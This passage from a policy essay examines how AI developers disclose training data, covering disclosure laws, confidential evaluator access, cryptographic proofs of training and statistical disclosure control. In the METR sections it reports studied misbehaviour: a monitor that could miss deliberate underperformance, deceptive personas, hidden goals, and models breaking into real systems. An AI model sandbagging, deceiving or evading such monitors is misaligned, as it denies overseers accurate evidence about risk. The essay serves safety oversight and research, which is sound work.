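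Full openness did not guarantee a clear account of the data mixture. The three releases with an adequate breakdown by domain, including Olmo 3, were all fully open. The two with an adequate breakdown by language, including Llama 2, were both open-weight, so no release gave both. Even Apertus, which was designed to be multilingual, got no point for its language breakdown. An analyst can download Apertus's data and count, but that takes far more work than reading a table. Fully open developers could publish these tables at almost no risk, because they have already released the data the tables would summarize.

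Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the one before it in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Across all 24, developers lost 38 points and gained 28. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Microsoft's Phi models rose from 5 to 9 and then dropped to 3.

A developer's total score can stay the same even when it stops disclosing some information. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained points for its account of web crawling, domain composition and hardware, and lost three others, including one for the models it depended on. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta explained its processing better, yet it lost the point for languages. A developer may lose a point because it kept an old practice and didn't mention it again, not because it decided to hide something. Islam and Zaman therefore suggest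 that each new release should state which earlier descriptions still apply.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies and covers both open and closed models, supports the same conclusion. Its 2024 edition found that transparency had improved, but its 2025 edition found that it had declined again. The 2025 edition also found, as Orr notes, that training data remained among the things companies were most secretive about, particularly how they acquire it and what its properties are.

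### Three ways a disclosure law can fail

Requiring more detail would not necessarily fix this. Shen and colleagues find three gaps in current policies on AI data disclosure. They use American nutrition labels, which many advocates treat as a model, to show how hard disclosure rules are to enforce.

The specification gap is the difference between what a disclosure law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. Shen and colleagues identified the minimum disclosure needed for each of several aims. A description is enough to show that a developer drew on varied sources. People who want to know whether their name is in the data need to be able to query it, which no current law requires. To judge whether a dataset represents a population, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Safety analysts face the same gap because existing laws were written mostly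 with copyright, privacy and consumers in mind. An analyst with a question about virology papers, for example, needs at least a figure for those papers.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the rules require and what companies do. California's law names no agency to enforce it. The state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. Checking whether disclosures are true is even harder. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies that oversee food labels later gave up random checks. Laboratories can measure the vitamins in food, but nobody can determine how many documents a model was trained on by questioning the finished model, though audits and cryptographic proofs may eventually help.

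Even accurate disclosures can have little effect. Consumers may not understand them, or may find that every competing product has the same fault. Companies may also over-report. After US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty. A developer could likewise list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

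Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. The impact gap then matters less for safety, because specialists would read the figures from the start. But this doesn't prevent padding, and a specialist may waste weeks on a list of thousands of undifferentiated sources.

### Lawsuits, cost and private conversations

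Apart from competition, developers also have a legal reason to be vague, since the sources they name may sue them. Shen and colleagues think a developer may rationally choose the small penalty for breaking a disclosure law over the much larger liability that an honest answer could bring under copyright or privacy law. Open Future accepts that openness can backfire by drawing scrutiny to the people who open their datasets.

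The EU designed its summary partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so a developer can hardly object legally that it might do so. This argument is sound, but developers still have an incentive to disclose little. Safety analysts could partly avoid the problem by asking for facts that do not identify anyone's work, such as the share of biology in a dataset, which a publisher would struggle to sue over. Pleias instead builds its datasets from text that it is free to republish. However, its models are small, and the developer of a leading model would have to give up much of the web to do the same.

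Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, note that four of the first five summaries passed, most of them from small teams, and that Apertus got straight A's. They conclude that a well-funded laboratory should manage as well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to large companies, because an open project has to document its data anyway in order to publish it, while a large company may have gathered its data over years from crawls, licences and user logs. But a company that cannot reconstruct what its model trained on could not tell its own safety staff either.

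Personal data is the most serious obstacle to open datasets. Web text is full of names, addresses and stories about private people, and publishing a dataset spreads them further. Publishing an inventory instead avoids this, and Open Future argues that it would help people use their rights under European privacy law to see and erase the data companies hold about them. Even keeping a dataset secret does not fully protect the personal data in it. Islam and Zaman cite an experiment in which researchers recovered training examples, some containing personal information, from a model's outputs.

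The case for fuller public disclosure does not extend to users' conversations. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all state that they train on material from their users, and no responsible developer could publish it. Removing names would not be enough, because people tell chatbots so much about themselves. An analyst studying how a model learned to treat its users would want to read these conversations early on, but could do so only if the developer allowed confidential access.

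## The case for confidential access and proofs

A developer that refuses to publish a fact about its training data may still share it with a checker who has promised not to repeat it. Sharing a secret on these terms doesn't end its legal protection. The checker can then publish a conclusion without the evidence.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says, roughly, that Anthropic is letting outsiders in because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them. Some of that information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

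A checker can also ask better questions than those on a form. If a developer states that it removed papers on growing dangerous viruses, the checker can ask how the filter recognised them and whether it worked on papers in Chinese, read a sample of what the filter removed and what it missed, and follow up on any answer that makes no sense.

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) considers how to divide information between the public and trusted actors, such as a company's home government. He starts from a promise sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to share with such actors what they could not publish. For example, a company could tell the public that its security is good enough and give the government the details. Belfield also suggests that companies describe their pretraining data before training begins, including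 how much biological sequence data it contains and how they guard against poisoning. This advance notice would give evaluators time to prepare. He leaves open how much of the description should be public.

### Who can look now

The EU has the strongest legal channel for confidential disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 includes a form for this documentation. The form covers where the training data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, its size, its main domains and languages, and the checks for unsuitable sources and bias. The AI Office can request the completed form, but the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and ask only for what they strictly need.

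General descriptions are enough for much of this form, so a developer can leave out its domain mixture and filter rates. But the AI Office can ask for more information, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

Government institutes elsewhere depend more on cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute has mostly tested finished models under voluntary agreements. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Belfield counted that order among the rules that made companies report some facts before training.

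In October 2026 Anthropic began giving much deeper, "employee-like" access to an outside team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members use company hardware and have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Other developers have allowed more limited reviews. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies.

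*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set standards for their controls in January. Those standards will probably determine whether the auditors look at training data.

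### Private facts that changed a safety judgement

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its conclusions depended on. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR used an AI monitor to read GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. If training had rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the monitor could have missed deliberate underperformance. The people who ran the training know whether it rewarded such reasoning, but a tester with only the finished model would struggle to find out.

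METR asked Anthropic to answer a similar checklist for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers asked follow-up questions about training pressure on the model's reasoning and about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's argument, and the final one listed 12 because Anthropic had fixed many of them in its report. The answers to the checklist are still not public.

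Facts about training mattered most directly in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model was so similar to its predecessor that dangerous hidden goals were very unlikely. It then told METR privately how the scale and training had changed. From this and its own capability tests, METR concluded that the changes were plausibly too large for the older model's good behaviour to offer strong assurance about the new one.

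Private information also eased METR's concern that the many automated tasks used in post-training might have rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic shared more results from its scans of the tasks, and disclosed that one scan had failed on 4 percent of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor. A developer could publish aggregate statistics like these about its post-training data without revealing the tasks.

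Both reviews also support the developer's case for secrecy. The redactions in the 2025 report covered how Anthropic filters its training data, among other things. METR agreed that publishing the redacted material would plausibly help competitors and would do little for safety. It took much the same view of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, and said the redacted text had not greatly affected its conclusions.

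Later redactions hid more important evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

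METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows an even wider gap, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic put the speed-up that AI had brought to its research at less than double in the public version, but conceded in the private one that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

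These cases show that confidential access can change an expert's view, but they provide less evidence about data tables. The private facts about training concerned scale, post-training tasks and methods, and none of these judgements depended on the domain mixture of the pretraining data.

Preparing for an outside review can itself help a developer find what it has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A developer that had to open its training data to an auditor might likewise find a dataset it had forgotten to document.

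### Secure rooms

Statistical offices have let outsiders study confidential records for decades. In the United States, the Census Bureau and its partners run research data centres, many of them at universities. A researcher submits a proposal explaining why the project needs the confidential records. If the Bureau approves it, the researcher must pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking it. The researcher then works in a secure room, on a terminal connected to the Bureau's computers, and can't copy anything out. Staff release results only after checking that they don't reveal facts about any individual person or firm.

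A similar room for training data would suit questions that disclosure forms don't anticipate. An analyst could run a virology classifier over the dataset and leave with only one number. Another could test whether a quality filter had removed more text in some dialects than in others, as outsiders did with C4. Storage would not be a major obstacle, though running a large classifier over all the data would be expensive. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, for example, come to roughly 24 terabytes of text at four characters a token, which fits on a few hard drives.

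Staff at a census office check results for tables that expose a contributor. Staff checking results about training data would have a harder job, because they would also have to notice when a series of seemingly harmless questions reveals the developer's data mixture. An analyst who asked for the share of each of 24 web topics, one at a time, would have the table that the developer wanted to hide.

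It also matters who runs the room. The Census Bureau has no commercial reason to block an embarrassing finding about a firm, whereas a developer running its own room would be checking the work of its critics. An independent host would be better, but the developer would have to trust the host with a copy of the data or let it supervise access to the developer's servers.

### Proving a statement about the data

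A checker who inspects training data in a secure room still needs evidence that the model was trained on that data, and cryptography can supply part of it.

The simplest tool is a commitment. The developer computes a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single letter changes. It then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one fingerprint remains for the whole dataset. It publishes this fingerprint, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. Later, an auditor picks documents at random. For each one, the developer shows the document and the fingerprints that link it to the published fingerprint, about 30 for a dataset of a billion documents. If hashing these together gives the published fingerprint, the document was in the dataset on the day of the commitment.

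An auditor can estimate what a dataset contains from random samples. If 50 of 1,000 sampled documents are about biology, the true share is about 5 percent, give or take 1.4 points. Rare material requires larger samples. If an auditor reads 30,000 documents and finds no virus protocols, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that they make up less than one in 10,000 documents. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain nearly 100,000 of them.

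A commitment doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. The checker can re-run the training between two saved copies and see whether the result is close to the second. A model also predicts text slightly better just after training on it, so the checker can look for that improvement, which doesn't appear if the developer lists text that it never used.

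Re-running all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, so the checker re-runs only a random sample of segments. If the sample is 1 percent of the segments, a developer that falsified one segment has a 1 percent chance of being caught, and one that falsified 300 has about a 95 percent chance. The scheme is therefore better at detecting large lies about the mixture than small hidden additions, such as a few poisoned documents. The checker also has to see the data and the model, so the scheme makes confidential access more reliable but does not replace it.

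A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, so it would remove the need to see the training data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves each training step and combines the proofs, so that the final proof stays small however long the training lasts. *ZKPROV* (2025) cryptographically ties a language model to a certified dataset. It is faster because it does not prove every training step, but its guarantee is weaker for the same reason.

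The last option relies on processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that can run a program in a sealed mode and sign a statement of which program ran. A training program could fingerprint the data it reads and the finished model it writes, and the chip's signature would link the two. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured how much this mode slows down running models, but not training them.

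| Method | Largest model in the work above | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and samples | Does not depend on the model | Hashing the data once, then reading samples |
| Training transcript | 124 million parameters (GPT-2) | From a small part of the training cost up to all of it |
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters (an image classifier) | 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images |
| *ZKPROV* | 8 billion parameters | A few seconds per proof |
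| Sealed chips | 70 billion parameters, not in training | Under 7 percent for typical queries |

Kaizen's checker takes only about a tenth of a second, but the developer's work is far too slow for a leading model. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, 3,200 times as many as Kaizen's classifier, and trains on millions of tokens per step.

Sealed chips are the most practical of these methods for large models, but they are vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000 read the traffic between processor and memory and extracted the keys that sign such statements. The need for physical access is some reassurance to a cloud customer worried about remote hackers, but here the party under suspicion is the developer, which may own the building where the machine is kept.

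All of these methods can also miss data that the developer did not disclose. Shen and colleagues distinguish whether the developer used the data it disclosed from whether it disclosed all the data it used, and they consider the second very difficult to verify without knowing what to look for. A proof that covers only pretraining would not reveal later training on virology papers. To close that gap, the proof would have to cover all training from the model's random starting weights to the exact version that customers use. Even then, the model can learn from text written by another model, which may pass on knowledge from data that no commitment covers. An auditor could roughly check the disclosure by estimating the training data mixture from the model's outputs, but this would be unlikely to reveal a small omission.

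Proofs also depend on accurate labels. If a classifier labels virology text as general medicine, even a flawless proof will confirm the wrong total.

### Goodwill, capture and closed doors

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but the comparison fails on the main point because a bank can't remove its supervisor.

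METR has some protection against capture. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It has also published unwelcome findings. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The terms of review have improved too. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions, but the new agreement gives it no such power over risk analysis.

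Still, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. That agreement could reflect either low risk or a friendly reviewer, and an outsider who can't see the evidence has little basis for deciding which.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outside scientists can spot weak investigations and help write safety standards. Companies can also learn from each other's methods, since they seldom share details privately.

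Developers fear that last benefit when the evidence concerns their data. The conflict is smaller than it looks because some secrets are more useful for safety than to a competitor. If one company finds a filter that reliably removes dangerous virology from training data, everyone is safer when its rivals copy it. Copying the best ratio of code to mathematics wouldn't have the same safety benefit. An evaluator could press the company to publish the filter but not the ratio, although the filter's details might also show a malicious reader which papers to look for.

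A law can address the reliance on companies' goodwill by requiring access and fining companies that refuse, as the EU's does. Finding enough reviewers is harder. The AI Accountability Lab counted well over 100 models that had a European training data summary or seemed to need one, while Anthropic alone has six embedded METR staff.

Checkers could save time by certifying figures instead of writing long reviews. Matulionyte's *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* discusses certifying datasets instead of publishing or summarising them, and warns that certification has its own problems of cost and effectiveness. For safety, though, a checker could certify something narrower than a whole dataset. A developer would commit to its data and publish a short table of figures, which the checker would test against random samples of the data.

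## The case for protected statistics

When a developer publishes a table about its training data, rivals can study it as closely as safety analysts can. Statistical offices face the same problem, because competing firms can read the tables about their industry.

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for Europe's statistical offices, divides protective methods into two types. Non-perturbative methods merge categories or leave figures out, so everything left in the table is true. Perturbative methods deliberately add small errors to the figures. According to the handbook's chapter on business tables, *Magnitude tabular data*, offices usually assume that the person trying to work out a firm's figures is a competitor or someone else who knows the trade well.

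A developer could use these methods to publish figures for subjects, languages and filters without exposing what any one supplier provided. Neither California nor the EU requires these figures.

### When to withhold a figure

Suppose a developer trained a model on a trillion tokens of biomedical and legal text and wants to publish this breakdown, in billions of tokens. The figures are invented.

| | Licensed | Public | Total |
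|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical text | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Legal text | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Three companies supplied the licensed biomedical text. Supplier A provided 150 billion tokens, B 40 billion and C 10 billion. Each wants to keep its figure secret from the other two.

The simplest protection is to use coarse categories. For example, one company might supply all of a developer's licensed virology data, and reporting that data in a broader biomedical row would hide the company among other suppliers. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), an American manual that has since become the Data Protection Toolkit, merging categories helps but generally can't remove every risky figure. Merging also makes the disclosure less useful for safety analysis, because an analyst worried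 about dangerous pathogens needs the virology row more than any other.

Offices also set a minimum number of contributors, usually three. If one company supplied everything in a cell, the total is that company's figure. If two companies did, each can subtract its own contribution to find the other's. Offices count companies, not contracts, so a publisher that licensed text through three subsidiaries would count once. The biomedical cell passes as long as A, B and C have different owners.

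A minimum of three contributors doesn't help much if one is far larger than the others. Under the dominance rule, an office withholds a cell if its largest contributors account for more than a set percentage of the total. In 2005 two US agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Center for Health Statistics, set the limit at 60 percent for the largest contributor. Contributor A provided 75 percent of the licensed biomedical text, so those agencies would have withheld the figure of 200.

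But an office that checks only the largest contributor's share can miss a risk. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a cell totaling 100,000, to which two firms contributed 50,000 and 49,000. Both shares are well below a 90 percent limit, yet the smaller firm can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the other contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent too high.

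Both manuals therefore prefer the p-percent rule, which tests for this kind of subtraction. An office withholds a cell if the total minus the two largest contributions is less than p percent of the largest:

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

With p set at 10, the left side is 200 − 150 − 40 = 10, which is less than the right side, 15, so the developer withholds the cell. If it published the 200, B could subtract its own 40 and conclude that A's figure is at most 160, which is within 7 percent of the truth. C could only conclude that A's figure is at most 190. The office needs to check only how closely the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contributor's figure, because no other contributor acting alone can make such a close estimate.

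Besides the choice of p, the rule involves a judgement about how much B already knows. The standard version assumes that B knows almost nothing about the smaller suppliers. If B could already estimate C's contribution to within 50 percent, a stricter version would require the small suppliers to provide at least 30 billion tokens between them instead of 15 billion.

Text suppliers probably know less about their own contributions than firms in a business survey do. A firm knows exactly what sales it reported, while a publisher knows how much text it delivered but not how much the developer's filters removed or how many times the developer trained on the rest. If so, the p-percent rule would protect suppliers more than they need.

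Both manuals tell offices to keep p secret. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology explains why, using the example of a cell whose true value is 100. If readers know that the office allows a margin of exactly 20 percent on either side, and they calculate that the cell lies between 80 and 120, they can conclude that it is 100. This secrecy would be awkward for a developer because outsiders could not tell whether it had withheld a figure under a reasonable rule or just did not want to publish it, though an auditor with confidential access could check.

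### Why one blank becomes four

If the developer removes only the 200 from the table, readers can recover it by subtracting the 300 in the same row from the total of 500. If the developer removes the 300 too, readers can subtract the 100 in the licensed column from that column's total of 300. If it also removes the 100, readers can recover that figure from the legal row (500 minus 400) and then calculate the 200. The developer therefore has to withhold all four cells. Withholding the other three to protect the first is called complementary suppression.

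| | Licensed | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical text | withheld | withheld | 500 |
| Legal text | withheld | withheld | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Readers can still work out that the dataset contains between 0 and 300 billion tokens of licensed biomedical text, since it contains 300 billion tokens of licensed text in total. They can't narrow this range, because every value in it fits the totals.

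That is far more protection than A needs. The formula in *Magnitude tabular data* requires the top of the range to reach only 205, because B would then subtract 40 and get 165, which is 10 percent too high. The developer could instead print a range of 180 to 220 for the licensed biomedical text, with matching ranges for the other three cells. In 2003 a researcher proposed publishing such ranges, but offices have not adopted the idea, partly because they think most users want exact figures. Safety analysts might well want the ranges, since 180 to 220 is much more informative than a blank.

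A supplier's permission can avoid the problem. Several US agencies ask a dominant firm whether they may publish a figure that exposes it. If A agreed, the developer would only have to protect B and C. A could subtract its own 150 and place B at no more than 50. That is 25 percent above B's true figure, so the developer could print all four cells. The developer could ask for this permission in its licensing contracts. In European trade statistics, only firms that request protection receive it, because the usual rules would remove too much of the tables.

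Complementary suppression gets harder when one company contributes to several cells. If B were also the only supplier of licensed legal text, it would know the withheld 100, subtract it from 300 and recover the 200. An office must also withhold the same figure in every linked table. For a developer, the linked tables would include those for each training stage and those in any forms it files in California or Brussels.

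Statistical offices protect large tables with software designed to lose as little information as possible. *Magnitude tabular data* reports a test of two such programs on seven artificial tables, the largest with about 148,000 cells. The better program withheld an extra 4 to 15 percent of the cells to protect the sensitive ones, and these extra cells held less than 4 percent of the total value. A detailed table of training data could therefore keep most of its figures, unless single suppliers dominated many of its rows.

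### Rounding and noise

An office can also print every figure but make some less exact. If the developer rounded each cell to the nearest 50, the 200 would stand for anything between 175 and 225. B could then tell only that A's figure was at most 185, which is well outside the 10 percent margin. Ordinary rounding can produce rows that don't add up, so statisticians developed controlled rounding, which rounds some figures up and others down to keep the table consistent. *Overview of statistical disclosure control*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics, compares two methods the office has used for its census: rounding combined with a minimum threshold, and small changes to the cells.

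Controlled tabular adjustment changes a risky figure just enough to make it safe, then adjusts other figures so that the table still adds up. In the example, the developer would print 205 and 295 for biomedical text and 95 and 405 for legal text. The totals would stay correct, and B's estimate of A would rise to 165, exactly 10 percent too high. No figure in the table would be off by more than 5 billion tokens.

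To add multiplicative noise, an office multiplies each company's figures by a number near 1.1 or near 0.9, chosen at random, before adding them up. If A and C got 1.1 and B got 0.9, the cell would become 165 + 36 + 11 = 212. The increases and decreases mostly cancel out when thousands of companies contribute similar amounts, but not when one company dominates, so the noise is greatest where a contributor most needs protection.

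Adjusted and noisy tables contain figures the developer knows are wrong. A company with a legal duty to disclose facts about its data could hardly publish such figures unless the law allowed it, and outsiders would find it harder to tell an error added for protection from a lie. Blanks, ranges and openly rounded figures don't have this problem.

Publishing percentages instead of token counts would do little to protect suppliers. *Magnitude tabular data* treats tables of ratios as generally safe, but not when readers can closely estimate the underlying quantity. Most makers of downloadable models publish the size of their pretraining data, so anyone can convert a percentage back into a token count.

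### When the total is the secret

These methods protect the 150, the 40 and the 10, but not the 500. Even if the developer withholds all four inner cells, readers can see that half of the model's training text was biomedical. A safety analyst would welcome this, since what the model knows probably depends more on the total than on whether the text came from a licensed archive or the open web. But the total is also part of the developer's data mixture, which it may want to hide from rivals.

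Census methods fit this problem badly because statistical offices want to publish totals. *Magnitude tabular data* calls summary figures for large groups perhaps the most important thing official statistics provide, and advises offices to avoid withholding totals wherever they can.

Newer methods don't necessarily solve this. Differential privacy uses random noise to hide whether any one contributor is in the data, but it is not designed to protect facts about the whole population (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, *Attribute Privacy*, 2020).

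The census rules would fit if the developers were the contributors. A regulator could collect the biomedical total from each leading developer and publish the sum, unless one company dominated it. The public would learn how much biomedical text the industry uses and whether the amount is growing, while each company's mixture would stay secret. But this wouldn't help an analyst who wants to predict a particular model's knowledge.

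The misfit is more serious the more the mixture is worth to a rival. If the mixture is worth little, the developer only needs to protect its suppliers, and the census methods are enough.

### Hiding a total on purpose

*Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers a data holder that wants to share its data but hide a fact about the dataset as a whole. One of its examples is a cloud company that shares records of how its computers performed but treats the proportions of different server types as a business secret. An AI developer that wants to hide its domain mixture is in a very similar position.

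The data holder first names a secret g, which can be any number calculated from the data as a whole, and sets a tolerance ε for how close a guess must be to count as correct. Summary statistic privacy is the probability P(|ĝ − g| ≤ ε) that the best possible attacker's guess ĝ falls within that tolerance after the attacker sees what the holder released. Lower values mean better protection. Lin and colleagues measure the loss of usefulness to honest users as distortion, the greatest distance the method can put between the real data and the released data.

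Lin and colleagues' method is close to rounding. The holder divides the possible values into bins of width s and publishes the midpoint of the bin that contains the true value. An attacker's guess succeeds if it falls within ε of the true value, so if all values were equally likely beforehand, the chance of success is at most 2ε/s. When the secret is an average, the distortion is s/2. Lin and colleagues proved that no other method with the same level of privacy could reduce the distortion by more than half.

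Suppose the developer in the example wants to hide how many tokens of biomedical text it used, which is 500 billion, and leaves the legal total out of the table. It considers the secret revealed if a rival can estimate the figure to within 25 billion. Before publication, the rival knows only that the figure is between 0 and 1,000 billion, and has a 5 percent chance of guessing that closely.

| Bin width (billions) | Published figure | Rival's chance of guessing within 25 | Largest possible error |
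|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 550 | 50% | 50 |
| 250 | 625 | 20% | 125 |
| 500 | 750 | 10% | 250 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5% | 500 |

Halving the rival's chance doubles the largest possible error. The first three published figures are off by the largest possible amount because the true figure sits at the bottom edge of its bin. The published figure in the last row gives readers no information, because the developer would publish 500 whatever the true figure was.

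A developer could print "500 to 750" instead of 625, which gives the same information and is easier to read. It could also announce the bin width, because Lin and colleagues assume the attacker knows the method. An office that uses the p-percent rule can't be so open about p.

The formula 2ε/s also offers a way to work out how narrow the European form's very wide size bands could safely become.

Data holders can hide a total or an average without hiding the detail behind it. Lin and colleagues tested their method on the daily views of 117,277 Wikipedia pages, treating the average as the secret. They shifted every page's figure by the same amount, which moved the average to the middle of its bin but kept the differences between pages. A developer could similarly publish the exact make-up of its biomedical text but give the total only as a range. If 2 percent of that text were virology and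 the total lay between 500 and 750 billion tokens, an analyst would know that the model had trained on 10 to 15 billion tokens of virology, but a rival would still not know the exact biomedical total.

The Wikipedia test also shows why bins can work better than noise. The secret was an average, and random changes to thousands of separate records hide each record but largely cancel out in the average. Lin and colleagues' method gave a better balance of protection and accuracy than three methods that add noise. The results were similar in a second test on home broadband traffic, although a few runs of a differentially private method did better by luck.

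### A mixture has many totals

Lin and colleagues' guarantee covers only one secret, but a mixture has many figures that add up to a known total. Suppose the developer also published the legal total in a bin 250 wide. Both totals would fall between 500 and 750, and since they add up to 1,000, both would have to be exactly 500. This case is extreme, but knowing the sum can narrow other ranges too. A developer would have to plan its ranges together, as a statistical office does with complementary suppressions.

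The guarantee also gives no easy way to work out the combined risk from several releases, such as a new table for each model version. And the guarantee depends on what rivals believed beforehand. An experienced data engineer doesn't think every biomedical share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and would often do better than the percentages in the table above.

*Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) deals with the last two problems. It measures how many times more likely a correct guess becomes after the release, in the worst case over what the attacker might have believed beforehand. A release with four bins has only four possible results, so it can make a correct guess at most four times more likely. A second release with four different bins could raise that limit to 16. The paper also studies tables in which one of the totals is the secret, which is close to the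 developer's problem. There, bins gave a better balance between privacy and usefulness than randomised response, a method that sometimes replaces the true answer with a random one. But this measure, too, protects only a single secret that the holder has named in advance.

Zhang and colleagues' attribute privacy is stricter. It protects a property of a whole dataset, and they cite trade secrets as one reason to want this. For example, if the biomedical share could be either below 20 percent or above 40 percent, whatever the developer publishes must be almost equally likely in both cases, so a rival learns very little about which is true. This can require a lot of noise. Wang and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the released data can be as different from the original as their scale allows.

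A guarantee strict enough to keep a competitor from telling whether a figure is 20 or 40 percent would also keep a safety analyst from telling, which would defeat the purpose of the disclosure if the analyst needs that figure. Such a guarantee makes more sense when the competitor and the analyst want different facts. For example, a developer might hide its ratio of code to mathematics while publishing the share of virology papers it filtered out.

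Attribute privacy applies a general framework called Pufferfish, in which the data holder lists the facts it wants to hide, the pairs of facts that readers must not be able to tell apart, and its assumptions about how the data arose. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) describes the framework as versatile but hard to turn into working methods. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) notes that users of the framework must specify what needs protecting. That step alone would improve arguments over training data. In xAI's case against California, the judge found the company's description of its secrets too abstract. A developer using Pufferfish would have to name the figures it wanted to hide, and summary statistic privacy would also require it to state how close to the true figure an estimate must be to harm it.

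Some developers and regulators already use simple ways to protect training data statistics. Meta gave rounded figures for four broad categories of Llama 3.1's data, and the European form uses ranges. Neither approach comes with a formal guarantee limiting how closely a rival could estimate the exact figures. Lin and colleagues did not test their method on a language model's training data, so their results don't show how much useful detail a real mixture table would lose.

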